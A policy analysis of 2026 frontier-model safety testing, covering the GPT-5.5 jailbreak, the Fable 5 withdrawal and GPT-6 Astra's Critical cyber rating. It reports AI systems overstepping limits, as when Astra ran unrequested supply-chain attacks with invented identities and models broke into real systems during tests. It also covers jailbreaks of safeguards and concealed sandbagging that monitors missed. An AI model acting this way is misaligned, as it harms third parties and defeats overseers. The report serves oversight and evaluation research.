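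OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity but below Critical. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not produced a working exploit of critical severity against well-protected, widely used software. A High rating requires adequate safeguards, so the decision to release GPT-5.5 depended on safeguards that UK AISI had bypassed.

### The jailbreak and the unverified fix

Those safeguards had several layers. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast filter picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI model checked them and blocked dangerous answers. OpenAI could also investigate and ban suspicious accounts. Security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions through a vetting programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

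UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. Developing it took six hours of expert work. The institutes had bypassed the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet just as thoroughly in 2024, but the GPT-5.5 jailbreak would give an attacker access to a far more capable model.

It is hard to judge from the six hours how well the model is protected against a real attacker. OpenAI does not state whether it suspended account bans for this test, as it did in 2025. If it did, an ordinary attacker might have been banned before finishing. But if the method then spreads, only the first attacker has to spend the six hours.

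OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after UK AISI's discovery. It then gave the institute a version with what the system card calls a "configuration issue", which prevented UK AISI from verifying that the final configuration worked. OpenAI released the model without that verification. The Decoder places the issue in the deployed version, which would be more serious, but OpenAI's wording refers only to the version it gave UK AISI.

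Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring gave extra protection. But OpenAI had no obligation to listen to UK AISI, and he thought no developer should make this decision alone.

In the system card, OpenAI responds that other outside experts had also tested the safeguards. It says their work confirmed that later configurations better resisted jailbreak strategies seen earlier. The final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those testing campaigns.

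This is useful evidence, and it means OpenAI was not relying only on its own staff. But the public knows about it only from OpenAI, which does not name the testers or state whether they tried UK AISI's jailbreak. Blocking known attacks is also easier than resisting new ones. Hashim's criticism therefore still holds from the public's point of view, even if OpenAI had good reasons for its confidence.

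A rough calculation suggests how much work an independent check would have taken. Suppose that the fix had achieved nothing, and that experts would still find a new jailbreak every six hours on average, at a constant rate. The probability that they find none in *t* hours is then:

P(no jailbreak) = e^(−*t*/6)

If finding a jailbreak still took six hours on average, the chance of finding none in 18 hours would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Two or three working days without a jailbreak would therefore have been fairly strong evidence that the safeguards had improved. The six-hour average comes from a single case, though, and better safeguards might still not be good enough. Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI would have needed to correct the configuration, but the test itself needn't have delayed the release by much.

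OpenAI's rules did not require this check. Its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and the Preparedness Framework does not specify how many hours safeguards must withstand an expert attack. A jailbreak after six hours, or even six minutes, would therefore not count as a failure under any fixed standard.

### Testing a version other than the released one

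The mismatch between the tested and the released version matters less for capabilities than for safeguards, because a slightly earlier checkpoint can give a good estimate of what the final model can do. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final model but are available earlier. This would give evaluators more time, although the institute says it is still an open question how to define "similar enough".

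Safeguards depend on how the whole product is set up. Even a filter that works perfectly can't catch requests that never pass through it, and UK AISI found flaws of this kind in OpenAI's configuration in 2025. A test of one version can therefore miss a flaw that a developer later introduces while fixing another.

Developers could address this by agreeing to a short retest before release whenever they make a late change to the safeguards. They could also let evaluators attack the live product immediately after launch and restrict access if the safeguards fail. That would avoid a delay, but it would expose the public during the test, and changing a filter afterwards would not recover a stolen password or a copied file.

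UK AISI has continued to test OpenAI's models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers the institute's evaluations of alignment and of monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. UK AISI published simulated attack tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An evaluator that asks for models with fewer safeguards has to be able to contain them, and in October the institute described security changes to its own testing environment. It has also published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber test.

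### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so five leading American developers now had such agreements.

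CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's announcement gives the number but does not name the models or report the results. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, and unreleased models are commercially sensitive. But it leaves readers dependent on what the developer chooses to report. In 2024 the American institute published its methods and scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at length, whereas OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has only a few sentences on CAISI's findings. The White House has been secretive too. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

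NIST's description of the agreements mentions no power for CAISI to stop a release. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can receive a warning and launch anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that CAISI had no permanent legal standing, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. A private government warning may still persuade a company, especially if it concerns national security, but outsiders would have no way of knowing about it.

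CAISI is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. It is legitimate to worry about a director's ties to a company that CAISI tests, but if the administration can remove a director this easily, developers and the public have less reason to trust that the administration's disputes will not affect the testing.

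Carvao (2026) argues in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that the case for the agreements is strongest in cybersecurity, where finding a dangerous capability only after launch may be too late. He also warns that reviews without legal limits, clear standards, deadlines or a right of appeal could turn into a licensing system. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, feared that innovation would slow to "the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take a few days or a few weeks, but even UK AISI's lightest round of tests takes longer than a few days.

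## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, a limited release and a forced withdrawal

CAISI's agreements, as NIST describes them, do not include the power to stop a release, but the US government has other powers. On 12 June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, and Anthropic shut both down for all users. Two months earlier, Anthropic had chosen to withhold a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public.

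### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be so capable that, for the first time, staff spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use. An early version passed the review and went into use on 24 February. Tests then showed a large jump in hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

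The model could also turn software flaws into attacks. In one test, which left out some of the Firefox browser's usual defences, Anthropic gave it known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine. It wrote a full working exploit in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model on general sale. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, but the model still outperformed earlier ones when Anthropic removed both bugs from the test.

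On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. No rule required this, and the model's system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and in the areas it did cover, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk to be low. Anthropic thought the risk from novel biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

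Outside organizations also tested the model. METR and Epoch AI had access before the announcement, and partners not named in the system card reported that an early version completed a simulated attack on a company network that no other frontier model had finished. Anthropic included outside results in its risk assessment but cited only its own testing when explaining its decision to restrict the release. That decision was therefore Anthropic's own judgement, which the outside findings supported.

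*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two readings of the sentence about the policy, one that the policy failed to stop a dangerous release and the other that it was never meant to cover this kind of danger. Both can be true. The policy would have let Anthropic sell a model it thought too dangerous to sell, so outsiders could not have predicted this hold from the policy and cannot count on it to produce the next one.

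### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The organisations were meant to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had one as capable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It monitored partners for misuse but did not block their requests, because the release was small and targeted and the company wanted trusted defenders to be able to use the model's abilities.

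In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become slower than finding them, so the value of the hold depended on how quickly the software's owners could use the extra time to fix them.

A restricted release also creates risks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* cites the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that one private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project, and adds that this gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal the model.

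The start date of the release was also disputed. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, when Anthropic published the risk discussion its policy required. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that the discussion came late and that it would be unprincipled to count only the access given on 7 April as a public deployment. If a company can share a model with dozens of organisations before its release rules apply, an audit timed to the announcement may come after the first outside use.

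### UK AISI's simulated network attack

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on the same 32-step simulation it used for GPT-5.5, in which a model must go from scouting a company network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

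Mythos Preview took roughly 220 steps in all, 96 of them in its three complete attempts, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the attempts in which it finished the attack.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. UK AISI concluded, much as it did for GPT-5.5, that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones. The model's performance, too, was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

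UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, nine total successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which the first checkpoint had never completed and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the name "Claude Mythos Preview" came to cover both checkpoints, testing only the earlier one would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

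By June, UK AISI had also built a network with basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine, but still with no one actively defending it. No model had completed all 23 steps, though Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other.

### How Fable 5 reached the public

In April, Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June, states that Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards robust enough, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The change was less sudden than the dates suggest, because by 5 June outsiders had already spent about 1,000 hours attacking very similar safeguards.

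Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave trusted partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and released Fable 5 to everyone. On Fable 5, a simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When something is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic therefore expected Fable 5 to give attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. The filters also cover biology, where Anthropic was less sure than before that the model fell short of its higher threshold.

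No threshold required the cyber filters either, and Anthropic added them by choice. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for legal compliance, sorts cyber risk into two tiers. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that still need human input to complete large-scale operations.

Several outside groups tried to break these safeguards before the launch, although many tested Opus 4.8 with similar protections rather than Fable 5.

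| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
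| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

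The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might do both. UK AISI's test is more informative because its experts chose their own methods and attacked the final safeguards. They could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks, but they were still adapting their attack when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI also warned that these were interim results from a compressed testing period, and that the hours it needed were not a fair way to compare Fable 5 with other models.

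Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it did not define "withstand". UK AISI broke the safeguards within hours if one harmful answer counts as a failure, but if only a complete attack counts, they held throughout the period covered by the interim results. This ambiguity mattered little to the launch, which Anthropic controlled, but a similar one soon arose in a decision it did not control.

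### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side of the withdrawal. It quotes neither the government's order nor the report that prompted it.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, it issued an export-control directive, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

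Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, so outsiders can learn little from it about how the filter would handle a new one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

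The fix may have done little to improve security. When the classifier blocks a request, it goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. A user could still get much the same answer unless the older model's own safeguards block the request. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was harmless, the new filter mainly helped to get the model back on sale, with some drawbacks for programmers.

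On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to both models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government evaluators, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. In September it released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same two forms. In October, Glasswing members moved from a temporary restricted-access arrangement into a wider, standing programme that gives qualifying security professionals one of three levels of access.

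### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only one kind of behaviour. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique even less serious than most narrow jailbreaks. It had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the technique got only requests within that margin past the filters. No one had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic also argues that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so if any bypass were grounds for a recall, no capable model could stay on the market. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a commentary on LessWrong, similarly objects that everyone already knew determined experts could jailbreak anything.

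The best reason for acting anyway is what the model behind the filters can do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and by 12 June two groups had got past part of them, which may be a sign of other weaknesses. Officials who had just received such a report might not have known how much the technique could get past, and losing a product for a few days does less damage than a successful attack on a hospital or a bank.

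This argument supports a short suspension better than one of 18 days. The most important question was whether the jailbreak gave people anything they could not get elsewhere, and testing that required only Amazon's prompts and some models already on sale. Anthropic's results, if correct, removed most of the case for keeping Fable 5 offline, but Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only Anthropic's word for that too.

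The order was also a poor fit for the danger. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, including American criminals, but the order restricted only foreign nationals. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and which trusted partners were using for defence. Even American defenders lost access for two weeks to the model Anthropic had given them to get ahead of attackers.

### A government order and a voluntary hold

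Both models became unavailable to the public because of their hacking abilities, but only the decision on Mythos Preview was Anthropic's own. Anthropic held that model back before any general release and chose who could use it and on what terms. No outsider could have stopped it from ending the hold. The government acted on Fable 5 after its release. Anthropic had to comply, though it could decide how, and it needed the government's agreement to bring the model back in full.

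The order shows that a developer's control over release is not absolute, even though Anthropic itself decided on the Glasswing hold and the launch of Fable 5. It also shows the weakness of an improvised veto, since Anthropic's post mentions no published test that Fable 5 had failed, and customers had no warning. A voluntary hold is easier to plan around, but it protects the public only as long as the company chooses to keep it in place.

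### What an agreed standard would have settled

After the withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponization: how much human skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
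4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for capability gain and low for breadth. Anthropic's post does not give enough detail to score the other two criteria.

The scores alone would not have been enough to decide whether to withdraw Fable 5, because the proposal has no cut-off for a recall, no rule for combining the four scores and no independent body to assign them. It specifies a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. In that case Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but a government would reasonably want to act before then.

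A complete standard would also say who applies it, by when, and what happens as a result. Anthropic and the government could have agreed, for example, that a recall requires a jailbreak that works across many tasks and gives users abilities no model on sale already offers, and that CAISI must decide within three days. Fable 5 would then have been back within the week if CAISI had confirmed Anthropic's comparisons. If CAISI had found a larger danger, Anthropic would have known what to fix. Anthropic could also have used the rule before the launch to decide whether UK AISI's partial jailbreak was a reason to wait.

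A standard would also have to apply to every developer. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI released the model although UK AISI had not verified the fix. GPT-5.5 was still available in June, when Anthropic used it for comparison. The model behind Fable 5 was more capable, which could justify stricter treatment, but the two cases look inconsistent without a published rule that sets stricter requirements for more capable models.

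Capability gain is also measured against a rising baseline, as the institutes' 2024 model comparisons were. A jailbreak that would be alarming in June could score close to zero by December if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards in between.

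## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, a restricted release and a cancelled one

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Four weeks later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra but withheld the strongest cyber functions from most users. By the end of September it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

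### From a suspicion to a release

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

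OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although Astra took no part in it. OpenAI kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it formally rated Astra Critical.

The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system kernel, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break in. The experts supervised but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Developing an attack on the operating system took it less than 12 hours.

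The release began on 3 September, and OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. But it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked in tests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

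### How the release fits the framework

Under the framework, a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. This may still be consistent with the framework, because the model had no Critical rating in August and OpenAI listed the controls it wanted in the same post that announced its suspicion. A full halt could therefore have ended the day it began. The partial pause was more useful because it stopped some work until the controls were in place, and OpenAI imposed it more than three weeks before the formal rating.

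A framework cannot require safeguards for an ability that nobody has measured. OpenAI's tests showed the jump in ability only in the few days before the announcement, so any earlier work on a similarly capable version would have gone ahead under weaker controls.

The release decision went through the framework's usual internal process, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI published the Critical rating and its belief that the safeguards were adequate in the same post, while a new round of red-teaming was still under way. The post appeared two days before the release, which left outsiders almost no time to dispute either judgement.

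OpenAI relied mainly on refusals, filters and restricted access to prevent people from using Astra for attacks. To prevent Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for, it relied on training and on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it cannot automatically pause conversations through some technical interfaces.

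### What the outside testers found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the outside tests.

| Tester | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Model's raw reasoning; cyber classifiers off for the attack simulations; limited time | Unrequested attacks in simulation; more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Apollo Research | Near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
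| Irregular | Isolated tests without public internet access | Solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | A pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two versions with safeguards | Record virology scores; refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan, a security testing company | Version with safeguards | Planted instructions hijacked it in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
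| Four unnamed private groups | Test interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

Irregular's results alone might not have justified a Critical rating. Its paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes several new flaws that the model found and exploited, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and both of OpenAI's definitions of Critical involve hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts got a more alarming result, which is a good reason to believe the rating because OpenAI had a commercial interest in a lower one.

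The evidence on jailbreaks is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI's automated searches also found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. The four private groups found no qualifying jailbreaks, though they had less access than OpenAI's own attackers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, but the system card mentions only the institute's tests of alignment and monitorability.

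Apollo found a low rate of misbehaviour in Astra but did not consider it substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. This was because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When staff told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model covertly tried to underperform, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI's ratings of Astra as below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement depend on the model having tried its best. The finding doesn't undermine the Critical rating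 for cybersecurity, because deliberate underperformance can only make a model look weaker.

### UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

UK AISI had seen reports of models attacking real open-source software projects, and built a test to see whether Astra would do the same. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

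In some runs Astra went outside the exercise and carried out a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people would install. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, all without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results that UK AISI published on 28 September. With the cyber classifiers off, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but Astra's rate was 29.2%.

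UK AISI tested Astra before its release but published these results 25 days after the release began. OpenAI knew of the problem by 3 September. Its system card of that date includes earlier UK AISI results, in which Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, and it is unclear whether OpenAI already had the 29.2% figure or the comparison with older models.

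OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI had planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task, in some very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both results can be correct. The honeypot was two services inside the test's own infrastructure, while UK AISI's test included a whole simulated internet. UK AISI's figure also counts only completed attacks, so a weaker model might score lower just because its attempts fail more often. Even so, a customer who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected far less of this behaviour from Astra than from its predecessor.

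On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a zero rate in its test did not show that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. Transformer had earlier written, more bluntly, that the supposedly "most aligned model" had been quick to do what everyone had worried about for a month.

UK AISI's result may not predict how Astra would behave in a real environment, because Astra often considered that the test environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence of danger. But UK AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted scope. A model that attacks whatever it believes is simulated is still dangerous if it can mistake a real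 environment for a simulated one.

The other objection is that Astra may have thought it had permission. It often asked before it acted, which the two older models never did, and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. A person might also take that as a yes. But Astra sometimes went ahead even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

When UK AISI's instructions explicitly put the internet off limits, the number of runs with out-of-scope attacks fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500, or 0.4%. The rate in real use is probably different, since most users don't set impossible hacking exercises and OpenAI's classifiers are normally on.

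### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI abandoned a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests, with no sign that an outside evaluator took part. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections may not be enough for future models. UK AISI had shown OpenAI the same kind of weakness in GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier, which may have influenced what OpenAI tested for, though this is a guess.

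The framework could justify such a hold. OpenAI treats a model's own unauthorised actions as one of the two ways a Critical model could cause severe cyber harm. If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, a failure to stay within scope would be a reason to doubt that the safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's decision to release one model and hold back the other is harder to explain. GPT-6 Astra went out of scope in 12% of UK AISI's first runs, and OpenAI released it with extra monitoring. GPT-6.1 may have done worse. OpenAI may also have become stricter after further incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government statistics portal, which Australia's prime minister confirmed in September. Without a published limit and a score for each model on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether the model or the standard changed.

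OpenAI soon resumed the product line, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. On 1 December, UK AISI published tests of that model and GPT-6 Astra on a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

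The network was hardened and contained no planted route for an attacker, so the result independently supports the Critical rating that OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. The test was still easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, that no security team was responding, and that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended.

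According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests. This response addresses misuse, but not whether GPT-6.2 stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-6.1 did.

### When outside tests reached real systems

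UK AISI had good reason to simulate the internet when it tested Astra. On 25 July, it had started a routine cyber test with cyber classifiers turned off. The models had a real internet connection so that they could download tools as an attacker would. The instructions listed the practice networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the institute had identified 19 events in which models exceeded the limits of the test.

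Two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though the setup did not work. The remaining 17 involved another developer's models. In a news story reposted by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, UK AISI says Anthropic's Mythos model created fake identities to press people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. The institute later tested Astra for much the same behaviour. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test, and contained the activity within about an hour.

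Irregular intended its tests to be cut off from the internet and told the models that they were, but a configuration error left the connection open. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found there. This required only a basic security flaw, not a sophisticated escape. A model that has been wrongly told it is offline cannot easily recognise that it is doing harm.

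Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations, after a configuration error left a third party's test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic had suspended external cyber evaluations from 23 July. The pause reduced the immediate danger, but while it lasted, outsiders could not check the hacking abilities of the company's models, the same risk that had prompted the pause.

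### What safer testing costs

Evaluators and developers responded mainly by isolating tests more strictly. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began work on a white paper about containment. UK AISI made its own security changes and acknowledged in an October update that work remains. OpenAI recommended security controls to outside testers and began reviewing how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review also covers credential handling, when to stop a test, and clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents.

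Most of these changes are sensible, and some require only effort from an evaluator. Clear instructions about the internet might have prevented some of UK AISI's 19 events, and checking that a fictional company has no real website takes a minute.

Isolating a model makes a test safer, but often makes the results harder to interpret. A model without internet access cannot fetch the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may understate the danger. Simulating the internet restores some of that realism, but gives the model more chances to detect that it is being tested. UK AISI found that Astra detected the simulation, and calls this the main limitation of its results.

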